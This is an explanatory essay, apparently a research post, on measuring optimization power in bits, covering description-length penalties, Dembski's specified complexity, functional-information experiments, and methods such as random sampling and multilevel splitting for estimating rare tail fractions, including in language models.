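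Reporting a range is safer. Leaving out the incomparable outcomes treats them all as worse than the achieved one, which gives the highest score possible under any completed version of the ordering. Counting them all as better gives the lowest. Suppose a designer wants a car to be fast and safe, hasn't decided how to trade one against the other, and produces a design in the top tenth for each. If speed and safety are independent in the reference distribution, one design in 100 does at least as well on both, which gives 6.6 bits, but 19 in 100 do at least as well on one or the other, which gives 2.4 bits. With ten such qualities, the range runs from 0.6 to 33.2 bits. A design that does well on everything can therefore score high mostly because no priorities were set.

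### Thirty coin flips

Suppose someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string of heads and tails. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky asks how we know that this didn't happen because a mind wanted that string. There are 2³⁰ possible strings, about 1.07 billion. The observed string scores 30 bits, the maximum, under an ordering that ranks it above all the others. An observer who may choose the ordering after seeing the outcome can therefore give any outcome the maximum score.

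A commenter found the same ambiguity in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about the switch that saves the world. Another observer who cared only about the photon of waste heat might conclude that a photon maximizer had hit the switch by accident.

Yudkowsky's answer uses minimum message length, a formal version of Occam's razor. By this standard, the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest total message, counting both the explanation and the data described with its help. Suppose a sender has to tell a receiver which string came up. Without any theory of the coin, this takes 30 bits. The sender can instead start by stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is. If its power is s bits, only one string in 2^s is good enough, and picking out the actual string from those takes 30 − s more bits. So mentioning the goal shortens the message only if stating the goal and the power takes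 fewer than s bits.

For thirty heads, the goal might be "more heads is better". Suppose this takes 5 bits to state. The power is a whole number from 0 to 30, which takes another 5. The receiver can work out the string from these, so the message is 10 bits long instead of 30. For the random-looking string, the sender has to spell out the string to state the goal, which takes 30 bits. Adding the power makes the message longer than the string alone.

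### Charging for the description of the goal

By the same idea, we can correct the score by subtracting K from the optimization power, where K is the length in bits of the ordering's shortest description. The descriptions use a binary code that we choose before seeing the outcome. It must be a prefix code, meaning that no complete description is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where a description ends. A code for four orderings could use 0, 10, 110 and 111.

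If the outcome is drawn from the reference distribution, with no optimizer at work, the correction guarantees that the probability of any ordering in the code scoring K + m bits or more is at most 2^(−m).

The proof starts with a single ordering. An outcome scores t bits or more only if its tail fraction is at most 2^(−t). All the outcomes that score this much belong to the tail of the lowest-ranked one among them, and that tail has a probability of at most 2^(−t). An outcome drawn by chance therefore scores t bits or more under this ordering with a probability of at most 2^(−t). With eight equally likely states, for example, it scores 2 bits or more one time in four.

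Now take all the orderings together, and set t to K + m for each one. An ordering with a description of length K reaches that score with a probability of at most 2^(−K−m). The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances (the union bound), so

P(some ordering scores K + m or more) ≤ 2^(−m) × (the sum of 2^(−K) over all orderings).

By Kraft's inequality, the sum in brackets is at most 1 for any prefix code, which completes the proof. The inequality holds because an endless string of 0s and 1s produced by fair coin flips begins with a particular description of length K with probability 2^(−K). The string can't begin with two different descriptions, since the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer, which a prefix code forbids. The probabilities therefore add up to at most 1. For the four-ordering code above, the sum is 1/2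 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

The argument about a single ordering fails if the ordering has gaps or cycles. When none of the eight states can be compared with each other, a random outcome scores 3 bits every time instead of one time in eight. The guarantee therefore requires repairing the ordering first.

Here is the correction applied to some runs of 30 flips. The description lengths are rough guesses, since they depend on the code.

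| Result | Ordering | Score | K | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty heads | More heads is better | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 27 heads, 3 tails | More heads is better | 17.9 | 5 | 12.9 |
| 15 heads, 15 tails | More heads is better | 0.8 | 5 | −4.2 |
| 010001101100000101001110010111 | The binary numbers, listed in order, come first | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| A string with no pattern | This string comes first | 30 | 35 | −5 |

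The string in the fourth row looks random, but it lists 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on, so it has a short description. For a string with no pattern, K has to be about 30 or more. If each of the 2³⁰ strings had its own ordering with a 30-bit description, those descriptions would bring Kraft's sum to 1 and leave no codeword for any other goal. In a code that can also express "more heads is better", the descriptions of those 2³⁰ orderings must be longer than 30 bits on average.

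The guarantee means that chance produces a net score of 25 bits or more, under any ordering, at most once in about 34 million runs. The net score doesn't include the 5 bits that the sender of a message needs to state the power, because the guarantee covers every score at or above the threshold.

The guarantee is worthless if someone designs the code after seeing the flips, because they could give a one-bit description to the ordering that favours exactly that string. K also can't always be computed, since no program can find the shortest description in every case. Any description that someone does find is at least as long as the shortest, so using it can make the net score too low but never too high. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, subtracts a similar term in a measure that scores policies instead of outcomes.

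### Hanson's objection and repeated observations

The economist Robin Hanson commented on *Optimization* that without a narrow enough prior over possible preferences, we could explain any behaviour as optimizing some preference. He found it interesting that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

Yudkowsky replied that an observer should believe in a system's preferences in the same cases where the sender of a short message would mention them, which is when beliefs about the preferences make some outcomes more surprising than others in advance. He added that most things we usefully call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than the time between our observations. He thought that expecting this much stability is enough of a prior for dealing with aliens or evolution. Things of the same kind, such as people, also often have similar preferences.

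Penalizing a goal by K bits is equivalent to giving it a prior probability of 2^(−K), so a very loose prior penalizes every goal heavily. If the prior is spread evenly over a billion target strings, each has a penalty of about 30 bits, and a single run of flips can't provide more than 30 bits to offset it. Under this rule, a loose prior stops an observer from detecting real goals until she has seen more, rather than letting her see goals everywhere.

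Repetition can make up for a long description, because she has to describe the goal only once. Suppose a second run of 30 flips gives exactly the same patternless string as the first. The chance of both runs matching a given string is 2⁻⁶⁰, so the score is 60 bits. The description still takes 35 bits, which leaves a net score of 25 bits, the same as for thirty heads. In a later post, Yudkowsky makes the same point with aliens who keep making cheesecakes in many different places and times. That would not look like a coincidence, even if cheesecake seemed an odd goal for an alien.

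Repetition can also show whether the operator was aiming for the switch setting or the photon. If the operator sets a hundred switches to 1 and the waste heat leaves in a different form each time, the outcomes keep scoring well under the goal "switches at 1" but not under "emit a photon like that one". A single event may not distinguish the two goals. Yudkowsky conceded in the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* that for a single problem, stating the goal may not make the message much shorter than stating the output.

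In his account, an observer uses some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimizer, some to work out its target and some to work out its power. He calls whatever the resulting theory predicts beyond that evidence "epistemic profit".

### Coins, falling bodies and other explanations

A net score of 25 bits makes chance a poor explanation of thirty heads, but it doesn't show that the coin has a goal. Similarly, a low p-value can count against chance without showing what the right explanation is. Yudkowsky gives the example of a coin that always comes up heads. Saying that the coin wants to come up heads adds nothing, because "the coin always comes up heads" is just as short and predicts just as much. He therefore requires an explanation in terms of goals to improve on the best one that doesn't mention them.

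He argues that it tends to do so when people can disturb a system enough to make its intermediate steps unpredictable while its final outcome stays predictable. The driver on her way to the airport is an example. Suppose she makes twenty trips from different parts of the city, each with ten three-way junctions and only one sequence of turns that gets her there in time. Listing all her turns takes 317 bits. For a receiver who has a map, "she is driving to the airport and knows the way" might take 20 bits, and it would also cover a twenty-first trip from somewhere new, which a list of past turns would not. A physical model of her brain would be enormously long.

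The best description depends on who is using it. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict humans from the movements of their parts, as we predict machinery, without needing the idea that humans want anything.

A commenter on the October post raised a harder case. Physicists can derive the motion of bodies under gravity from the principle of least action, which assigns a number, the action, to every path the bodies could take between two given states. Roughly, the bodies follow the path with the lowest action. (Strictly, small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to a first approximation, and it isn't always a minimum.) The commenter couldn't predict the path of several interacting bodies, but found afterwards that it had a lower action than any path he could have come up with, much as Kasparov's moves turn out to be better than the commenter's own. He asked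 whether the principle was therefore infinitely intelligent.

Penalizing long descriptions doesn't help here, because "less action is better" is short and the actual path gets an infinite score if all conceivable paths are equally likely. Two other considerations do help. First, Newton's laws make the same predictions at about the same length without ranking any paths, so mentioning a goal adds nothing. Second, counting all conceivable paths equally is the wrong baseline. The bodies would follow a path of this kind in any world with the same physics, so the tail fraction is 1 and the score is 0.

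The bodies also fail a test that Yudkowsky mentioned in the comments on his September post. An optimizer should reach the same end from many starting points, whereas a simple chain of causes ends up somewhere else if anything disturbs it. A driver who meets a closed road still gets to the airport, but a planet knocked off course follows a new orbit and doesn't return to the old one.

The choice of baseline also answers a worry raised by a commenter on *How to measure optimisation power*. The commenter suggested inferring a system's goal by scoring the system against every possible goal and choosing the one with the highest score, but noted that every system would then have the goal of making the laws of physics hold and would achieve it perfectly. Realistic reference probabilities reduce that score to about 0, as they did for the earlier list padded with outcomes that break those laws.

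Milder cases remain. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence*, another of Yudkowsky's 2008 posts, suggested that a ball falling through a pinball machine "wants" to minimize its potential energy. Another commenter asked for an example of anything that isn't optimization, and one reply was that everything optimizes to some degree, just as everything has some weight. *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame* accepts a similar case, in which a container of gas becomes more mixed and so moves up an ordering by entropy, although no part of it is doing the optimizing.

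Systems like a ball rolling downhill can have positive net scores against a baseline of random positions. But "the ball rolls downhill" is as good a description as "the ball prefers to be lower", so by the message-length criterion we gain nothing by attributing a goal to the ball. Whether we call it a weak optimizer or not an optimizer seems to be a matter of convention, and the choice doesn't affect the rest of the calculation.

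### Machines of unknown purpose

Sometimes an observer can recognize optimization without knowing what it is ultimately for. Yudkowsky mentioned this in September 2008 and discussed it at length in *Recognizing Intelligence* that November. He imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a machine. Its cables are flexible high-temperature superconductors carrying heavy currents, and dozens of gears mesh perfectly. He doesn't know what the machine does, yet it seems obvious that somebody designed it.

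The measure needs an ordering, but the ordering doesn't have to come from the final goal. His explanation is that the parts solve problems that arise on the way to many different goals. Hard metal keeps its shape, which is useful for any long-lasting purpose. Gears transmit force, and most randomly shaped gears would jam or fly apart. So an observer can score the parts by orderings such as "carries current with little loss". If this ordering takes 12 bits to describe, and one natural mineral formation in a billion conducts as well as the cable, the score is 29.9 bits and the net score is 17.9 bits, whatever the current is for.

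Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* puts the inference in terms of probability. The explorer doesn't know the builders' goal, but many goals would lead capable builders to use an efficient way of moving energy. If half of all goals, weighted by simplicity, would lead to a cable like this, then the probability that unknown builders would produce one is about a half, compared with one in a billion for geology. The article's rough test for such a shared strategy is whether it would best serve at least 90% of all goals that can be written as workable programs of between 20 and 1,000 bits. The article stresses that such strategies serve most goals but not all. For example, a builder whose goal was to make paperclips without using superconductors would leave superconductors out.

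As Yudkowsky acknowledges, the inference assumes that the aliens' goals have some regularity. If their goals changed at random from moment to moment and from place to place, they would have no use for lasting parts, and they would be as likely to produce a cloud of dust as a superconductor. An explorer who says she has no hypothesis about their goals is still assuming this regularity. Penalizing description length relies on the same assumption, because it gives simple goals a higher prior probability.

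One commenter objected that bombs are machines designed to fly apart, so anyone who admires gears for holding together is already guessing at their function. That is true, but the argument still holds because the guess is short and the 12 bits account for it. Another commenter noted that biological evolution has also produced gears and electrical conductors. A high net score for the cable is therefore evidence of optimization, and only further knowledge about the planet could show whether intelligence was involved. The explorer also can't tell from the cable alone whether carrying current was the whole aim or a step toward something else.

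### Specified complexity

One commenter told Yudkowsky that he was close to restating the watchmaker argument, in which the intricacy of living things proves that God designed them. There is a modern version of that argument whose mathematics closely resembles the corrected score. It comes from William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who is one of the best-known advocates of intelligent design. Dembski, in *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, defines the specified complexity of an event E as

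SC(E) = I(E) − K(E).

I(E) is the base-two logarithm of one over the event's probability under some chance hypothesis, and K(E) is the length of its shortest description in a prefix code. He uses Kraft's inequality to show that the probability of chance producing an event with n or more bits of specified complexity is at most 2^(−n), the same bound proved above for orderings.

His examples also parallel the coin flips. Any particular list of ten people's birthdays has a probability of about 1 in 4.2 × 10²⁵, or 85 bits, and describing most lists also takes about 85 bits. If all ten people were born on 1 January, the list is just as improbable but its description is very short. In poker, the descriptions "royal flush" and "single pair" are about equally long, but a royal flush has 19.3 bits of improbability and a single pair only 1.2.

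Dembski's description picks out one event, such as "at least 27 heads", whereas the description for optimization power gives a ranking, "more heads is better", and the outcome sets the threshold at 27. *Order, Organization, and Randomness*, a philosophical paper on mathematical definitions of life, calls the information-theoretic version of Dembski's concept "mathematically hybrid" because it subtracts a length from the logarithm of a probability. Kraft's inequality seems a good enough reason to do so, both for Dembski's concept and for optimization power.

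The serious dispute is about what follows from a high value. Dembski has claimed that neither chance nor natural law can generate what he calls complex specified information, and that it reliably indicates intelligent design. Elsberry and Shallit (2009) reject these claims in *Information theory, evolutionary computation, and Dembski's "complex specified information"*. Critics mainly object that a tiny probability counts only against the hypothesis used to calculate it. If that hypothesis is that the parts of an organism came together at random, with every arrangement equally likely, then a high value rules out random assembly, which no biologist believes in. Ruling out evolution would require the probability of the organism given mutation and selection over its actual history, which nobody knows how to calculate. The TalkOrigins Archive's *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates* criticizes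 both the use of uniform probabilities and the argument from ignorance, in which design is accepted by default once the known alternatives have failed.

An example from the comments on *Recognizing Intelligence* shows how much the measure depends on the reference distribution. A salt crystal in the shape of a perfect dodecahedron would be strong evidence that someone had shaped it, because salt naturally forms cubes. A cube of salt is just as easy to describe. If we calculate its probability as though the atoms had been thrown together at random, the cube also scores an enormous number of bits, although it needed no designer. If we instead use the way salt actually crystallizes, the cube scores zero and the dodecahedron still scores high. Penalizing long descriptions therefore protects against choosing the target after the event, but not against a bad reference distribution.

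Yudkowsky says that when he explains optimization to popular audiences, someone usually objects that creationists argue the same way when they say that shaking a box of atoms would almost never produce a rabbit. He replies that creationists are right about the box but overlook natural selection, which non-randomly keeps some chance mutations and discards others, and so accumulates enough complexity over billions of years to produce rabbits. On his account natural selection is itself an optimization process, so a rabbit should score very high, and the score is no evidence that anyone designed it.

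## Estimating the tail fraction

Once someone has chosen the outcomes, the reference distribution and the ranking, only the tail fraction remains unknown. A rough estimate is often good enough, because a factor-of-two error changes the score by one bit, however large the score is.

### Exact counts

In a small outcome space, one can list and count the outcomes, as with the eight states. Some larger spaces can be counted exactly without a list. Suppose someone rolls ten dice, wants a high total and gets 50. There are 6¹⁰, or 60,466,176, equally likely rolls. Instead of going through them all, a program can add one die at a time and track the number of ways to reach each total. One die gives each total from 1 to 6 in one way. With a second die, the program finds the number of ways to reach 7 by adding up the ways the first die could show 1 through 6, which gives six. After the tenth die, the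 program has done a few hundred additions and finds that 174,746 rolls total 50 or more. The tail fraction is about 1 in 346, and the score is 8.4 bits.

This works because each die contributes to the total regardless of what the others show. Most interesting rankings can't be split into independent contributions like this. The value of a chess move depends on where the other pieces are, and the effect of one amino acid in a protein depends on the rest of the chain.

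### Random draws

The general method is to draw outcomes at random from the reference distribution and record what share of them rank at least as high as the one achieved. If 30 of 1,000 draws do, the tail fraction is about 0.03 and the score is about 5.1 bits. When the fraction is small and s draws rank at least that high, the typical error in the score is about 1.4/√s bits. With 100 such draws, the error is about 0.14 bits, and with four it is about 0.7. The size of the outcome space does not affect this error, just as a pollster does not need a larger sample for a larger country.

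An outcome worth at least k bits turns up on average once in 2ᵏ draws, so each extra bit doubles the average number of draws needed to find one.

If no draw succeeds, the estimated tail fraction is zero and the estimated score is infinite, but the draws still give a lower bound on the score. If the tail fraction is F, the chance that all n draws miss is (1 − F)ⁿ, or about e^(−nF) when F is small. This falls to 5% when nF is about 3, so with 95% confidence F is at most 3/n and the score is at least log₂(n/3). For example, if a million draws all miss, the score is at least 18.3 bits with 95% confidence.

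If none of n random draws is at least as good as the outcome, the draws suggest a lower bound on the optimization power but don't show how much higher it is. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when a probability is far below 1/n, n draws almost always produce zero hits, so they can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. Those probabilities correspond to 33.2 and 66.4 bits.

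### Random weight guessing

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called a policy, to choose actions that earn a high total reward, called the return. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) measured how often a policy does well without training. The policies were small neural networks, and the outcome space was all possible settings of their weights, so strictly this scores plans rather than results in the world. For the reference distribution, they drew each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They ranked the networks by average return over 20 attempts at the task.

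They drew 10,000 networks for each of three designs and tested them on five standard control problems. The table gives their results for the largest design, which has two hidden layers of four units each. The "solved" level comes from public leaderboards, and the last column converts the results to bits.

| Task | Return that counts as solved | Best of 10,000 random networks | Return reached by 1 in 1,000 | Score for solving it, in bits |
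|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | at most 10 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 | 73.5 | about 10 to 13.3 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −123.3 | −149.2 | at least 11.7 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76.0 | −81.4 | at least 11.7 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | −939.5 | at least 11.7 |

In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and the highest possible return is 200. Even with the simplest design, which has no hidden layers, random networks solved the task more than 3% of the time, so solving it is worth about 5 bits. At least one random network in 1,000 gets 200, so no learning algorithm can score more than about 10 bits on this task. For the last three tasks, no random network reached the solved level, so the 10,000 failures give only a lower bound of log₂(10,000/3) bits.

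These figures depend on the reference distribution. Oller and colleagues found that drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one changed almost nothing, but adding bias terms, which are constant inputs to each unit, mattered much more. In MountainCar, a return of −144.2 puts a network with no hidden layers and without bias terms in the top thousandth, which corresponds to 10 bits. With bias terms, the best of 10,000 such networks reached only −158.1, so the same return corresponds to at least 11.7 bits.

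Random sampling becomes impractical when good outcomes are rare. In the same study, testing 10,000 of the largest networks on Pendulum took 57 minutes on a 32-core machine. If solving Pendulum takes 30 bits of optimization, the same machine would need nearly twelve years to find one random network that solves it.

### Functional information

Jack Szostak, who studies the origin of life, introduced the same formula before Yudkowsky, in 2003, and called it "functional information". *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (Hazen et al., 2007) applied it to letter sequences, computer programs and RNA. The outcomes are all possible sequences, usually treated as equally probable and ranked by how well they perform some function. Functional information measures optimization power when some process aims at that function.

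One of their examples is a ten-letter message that has to bring the fire brigade to a house on the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so might some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible strings would bring a quick response, which gives 37 bits (the paper prints 36). The guess is crude, but if the right number were 4,000, the score would fall by only two bits.

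With molecules, researchers can estimate the tail fraction by experiment instead of guessing. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, Keefe and Szostak (2001) made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with a stretch of 80 random amino acids, and looked for ones that bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They attached each protein to the RNA that encoded it, exposed the proteins to ATP fixed to a solid support, kept those that stuck, copied their genetic sequences and repeated the process. After eight rounds, they had four unrelated families of proteins that bound ATP (Smith, Rosenow and colleagues, 2007, *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*).

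Szostak later told ASBMB Today, a magazine for biochemists, that such proteins were "on the order of one in 10¹¹ sequences", which is 36.5 bits. The outcome space is all chains of 80 amino acids, and the reference distribution is the random mixture in the library. The ranking has only two levels, because a protein either binds ATP well enough to survive the selection or it doesn't. The estimate's precision depends only on the number of successes, so it doesn't matter that the library held a tiny fraction of the roughly 10¹⁰⁴ possible chains.

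The figure is still uncertain by several bits. At one in 10¹¹, the library should have contained about 60 binders, but the selection produced four. Counting only those four gives one in 1.5 × 10¹², or 40.4 bits, so about 4 bits depend on how many binders the experiment is assumed to have lost. *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins* (Brem, 2001), a report on the work, adds that the early binders seem to have used their attached RNA to hold the ATP. In that case, protein alone would bind ATP less often, and the score would be higher. Brem also reports that 6.2% of the library bound ATP after eight rounds of selection. Using that percentage as the tail fraction would wrongly give 4 bits, because those rounds had already enriched the library for binders.

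A newer experiment shows how much the random mixture matters. Frumkin, Vassallo and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of antiphage functions from random sequence libraries*, put random genes into the bacterium *E. coli* and exposed it to T4, a virus that kills it. They used two libraries of about 100 million genes each, with every gene 50 random codons long (a codon is the three-letter unit that specifies an amino acid). In the library with roughly the natural mix of amino acids, 358 genes protected the bacteria, compared with 4,516 in the library that used only nine amino acids, most of them water-repelling. With the same test and ranking, protection from T4 is therefore worth about 18.1 bits against the first mixture and 14.4 against the second. Both figures are probably a little high, since the researchers counted only genes that were common enough among the survivors.

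Hazen and colleagues also cite measurements of how many more bits a improvement in function requires. Among RNA molecules that bind GTP, a relative of ATP, binding ten times as strongly takes about 10 more bits, so molecules that bind that strongly are about a thousand times rarer.

### Multilevel splitting

For rarer targets, one can use multilevel splitting, which expresses the tail fraction as a product of larger fractions that are each easier to estimate. To find the top one in a thousand people, for example, one can find the best tenth, then the best tenth of those, and then the best tenth again. Ten stages that each keep half the outcomes give 10 bits.

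The earlier run of 30 coin flips with 27 heads scored 17.9 bits under "more heads is better", because about one string in 237,000 does at least as well. To estimate that fraction by splitting, we start with 1,000 random strings and count those with at least 18 heads, which will be about 181. We then replace the other strings with copies of these survivors, to bring the total back to 1,000.

The copies are duplicates, so we randomize them while keeping at least 18 heads in each string. We pick a random coin in a string and flip it again. If the string still has at least 18 heads, we keep the new version, and otherwise we go back to the old one. After many such moves, the 1,000 strings are close to a fresh random sample of strings with at least 18 heads. We then count how many have at least 21, discard the others, and continue in the same way. The experiment would approximate the following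 exact fractions.

| Heads required | Share of the previous group | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.181 | 2.47 |
| 21 | 0.118 | 3.08 |
| 23 | 0.122 | 3.03 |
| 24 | 0.274 | 1.87 |
| 25 | 0.227 | 2.14 |
| 26 | 0.183 | 2.45 |
| 27 | 0.142 | 2.82 |

The shares multiply to 1 in 237,000, and the bits add up to 17.9. If the scrambling works perfectly, the typical error is about 0.27 bits. Even with a hundred re-flips per string between stages, the staged method takes about 600,000 checks, while random draws would need about 6.6 million for the same precision. The advantage grows quickly as the target gets rarer. A 100-bit target needs 100 stages with a share of one half each, and with 10,000 outcomes at each stage and perfect scrambling, the typical error is about 0.14 bits. Random draws would need about 10³⁰ attempts for a single success.

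The levels here were chosen in advance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes the adaptive version, which sets each new level from the current population, for example at its median. Nested sampling is similar but usually discards only the worst outcome at each step. With a population of 1,000, gaining one bit takes about 693 removals.

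Several things can go wrong, and most of them make the score too high. If the moves are too small or too few, the population consists of near-copies of a few ancestors and carries much less information than its size suggests. The population can also miss part of the target. Suppose thirty tails ranked as highly as thirty heads, with the ranking otherwise unchanged. A population selected for more heads would discard every string that was mostly tails, so it would never find the all-tails string. This would make the score only one bit too high, but the error could be far larger in a space with many separate groups of good outcomes.

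An unbiased estimator can also mislead. Suppose one returns 10⁻⁹ in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 10⁻³ in the remaining run. Its average is almost exactly 10⁻⁶, so it is unbiased if that is the true fraction. But almost every run will give 29.9 bits when the right answer is 19.9.

Splitting also needs intermediate levels. If the goal is to guess a password and every wrong guess is equally bad, the preference ordering doesn't provide any. The levels can come from any other score whose highest level is exactly the target, but someone has to find a score that rises as outcomes get closer to the target.

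### Tests against known answers

Research on language models offers some unusually careful tests of these methods, because the experimenters could find the right answers by brute force. Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, asked how often a small model would predict a particular word fragment, or token, given random input. The outcome space was the set of possible inputs, the reference distribution was a stated recipe for generating them, and the ranking had two levels, depending on whether the model chose that token. They were not scoring an optimizer. They picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ (29.9 to 16.6 bits) and established the true values with 2³² samples. Each method then had to estimate them with 2¹⁶ runs of the model, in most cases too few for random sampling to find even one input that produced the token.

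One of their approaches was importance sampling, which draws from a different distribution where the target is common and then corrects for the change. For the coins, one could use a biased coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so that about 65% of 30-flip strings have at least 27 heads. A fair coin produces any particular string with 27 heads only 0.000016 times as often as the biased coin does, so each such string counts as 0.000016 of a success. The average over all draws gives the right fraction for a fair coin.

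Wu and Hilton's other approach fitted a probability distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolated into the distribution's tail. One version split each internal state into two parts and paired each first part with every second part, which turned 2¹⁶ real samples into 2³² synthetic ones. This is valid if the two parts are independent. They found that importance sampling did better overall and that both approaches beat random sampling.

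Parulekar and Liu point out that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest tokens, and so returns zero. The pairing method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare probabilities, because the parts are not really independent. They applied multilevel splitting to the models' internal states instead. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting beat the pairing method on two of three models and nearly tied on the other. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the pairing method could do better. Their version of splitting samples from a distribution fitted to the internal states, so it is accurate only as far as that distribution resembles the real one.

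Overestimating the tail fraction underestimates optimization power. A method that errs toward large fractions is therefore better for supporting a claim that a process achieved at least a given number of bits. If importance sampling fails to find any outcomes in the tail, it estimates the fraction as zero, which would give an infinite score only because the search failed.

Sampling may sometimes be unnecessary. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), motivated partly by rare events, calculates the average output of a simple kind of neural network from its weights. The method has good guarantees only for untrained networks with random weights.

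### Extrapolating from the part one can see

Fitting a curve to the available samples and reading off the tail can give large errors, even in easy cases. A normal curve fits the number of heads in 30 coin flips very well near the middle, and it looks almost perfect on any sample of ordinary size. But it gives 16.2 bits instead of 17.9 for 27 or more heads, and 24 bits instead of 30 for 30 heads, which overstates the probability of 30 heads by a factor of about 64.

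Unlike the smooth tail for the coins, some tails drop abruptly. Hazen and colleagues found one in Avida, a simulated world of small computer programs that can copy themselves and evolve. They generated ten million random programs of 300 instructions each, with no evolution, and counted how many times each carried out the logical operation NAND. The share of programs that reached each count fell steadily up to 48, then dropped abruptly between 48 and 49 and again between 58 and 59. The drops appeared each time they repeated the experiment. Above 73, there were only isolated programs, at different counts in each repetition.

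Hazen and colleagues attribute the drop to several distinct ways of doing the job, each with its own maximum. Once the requirement exceeds the maximum for one kind of program, all programs of that kind drop out together. A smooth curve fitted to the counts below 48 would miss this drop, so it would predict too many programs beyond it and give too low a score for reaching them. Hazen and colleagues leave open whether such steps are common or peculiar to Avida. The GTP-binding RNAs may show something similar, but there are too few data to tell.

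Splitting is safer here because it measures the drop in the tail fraction when it reaches the level where the drop occurs, provided the population still includes the kind of outcome that survives past that level.

### Drawing a trained network at random

The largest published figure that looks like an optimization power comes from Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They studied Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million parameters. The outcome space is all possible settings of those parameters, and the reference distribution is the random one used to set their values before training. They estimate the chance of drawing a network that behaves like the trained one at 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), which is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per parameter.

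Their method starts at the trained network and moves away from it in a random direction until the model's predictions have changed by a set amount, a relative entropy of 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the volume of the surrounding region. The plain version is unbiased, but they say its estimate is almost always "millions of orders of magnitude too small", because a few rare directions that extend very far account for most of the volume. The estimator with one useful run in a thousand has the same problem on a smaller scale. They improve the estimate by favouring directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, using information that common training algorithms already collect. It remains unclear how close the result is to the true volume, but any large error is still likely to make the volume too small and the number of bits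 too large.

The 1.2 billion bits measure how improbable it is to land in a region of networks that behave like this one, which is different from the optimization power of training. Treating the two as the same would be like scoring a run of coin flips with an ordering that puts the observed string first. To score training, one would rank networks by how well they predict text and count every network at least as good as Pythia, including those that make quite different predictions. The region also leaves out exact duplicates elsewhere in the space, which one can make by swapping interchangeable units. Counting these duplicates would barely change the total, since a layer of 1,000 interchangeable units has 1,000! arrangements, which would lower it by only about 8,500 bits. Nobody knows how much counting the genuinely different networks would lower it.

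So the figure is best read as a rough ceiling on the score for training. Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume grows with the tolerance, so allowing four times as much change lowers the figure by about one bit per parameter, or 31 million bits.

Another of their experiments shows why the two quantities aren't interchangeable. They trained an image classifier normally and then trained a "poisoned" version, which still fitted its training images but was also trained to do badly on others. The poisoned network occupied a smaller region and so received more bits, although it classified new images less accurately. Under a ranking by accuracy on new images, it would have the lower optimization power. Scherlis and Belrose propose their measure for gauging how complex a network's behaviour is, and it seems much better suited to that.

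### Paying to count solutions nobody found

Tim Tyler, a commenter in the early discussions of optimization power, doubted that the tail fraction was worth estimating. He said that people who build optimization algorithms generally measure the time and memory needed to find a solution. In his view, counting the better solutions that an algorithm missed often takes a huge amount of computation, and dividing by the size of the solution space is usually pointless.

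Estimating the fraction often takes much less computation, because it doesn't require finding every better solution, or even one. Testing 10,000 random networks on CartPole took about three and a half minutes at most. Comparing two results on the same problem also doesn't require dividing by the size of the space. Suppose x is the better result and y the worse. If one in eight outcomes drawn at random from those at least as good as y is also at least as good as x, then x scores 3 bits more than y. One stage of splitting provides such a sample.

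Tyler is right that an engineer choosing between two algorithms for a job may need to know only which gives the better result, and bits can't change that answer. Bits are more useful for judging how hard the job is. For example, Oller and colleagues concluded that CartPole is too easy to be a good test of sophisticated learning algorithms because about one random network in thirty solves it.

His objection also holds for very rare targets with no intermediate levels. The chance of guessing a 60-bit password is easy to calculate exactly because the password rules determine how many passwords are possible. But if the target is a working drug or a proof, and we can't tell whether one failed attempt was closer than another, a million random failures show only that the score is at least 18.3 bits.

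## Reading the score as evidence and adding scores up

A process that does nothing still gets a score, because some outcome occurs and can be ranked against the others. To treat a score of 2 or 10 bits as evidence of optimization, we need to know how often chance alone would produce a score at least that high.

### What chance alone scores

An outcome drawn from the reference distribution has at most a 2^(−k) chance of scoring k bits or more, by the earlier proof about description lengths. For 10 bits, that is at most 1 in 1,024. If outcomes vary continuously and none tie, the chance is exactly 2^(−k), because the tail fraction is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

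The tail fraction is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if some hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the outcome came from the reference distribution, and "more extreme" means "more preferred". Some statisticians convert p-values to bits with the same formula and call the result an S-value, or surprisal. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, explain that an S-value of s bits is as surprising as s heads in a row from a fair coin. A process that has no effect on the outcome still meets the usual threshold for "statistical significance", a p-value of 0.05, one time in twenty. That threshold is 4.3 bits, slightly more surprising than four heads in a row.

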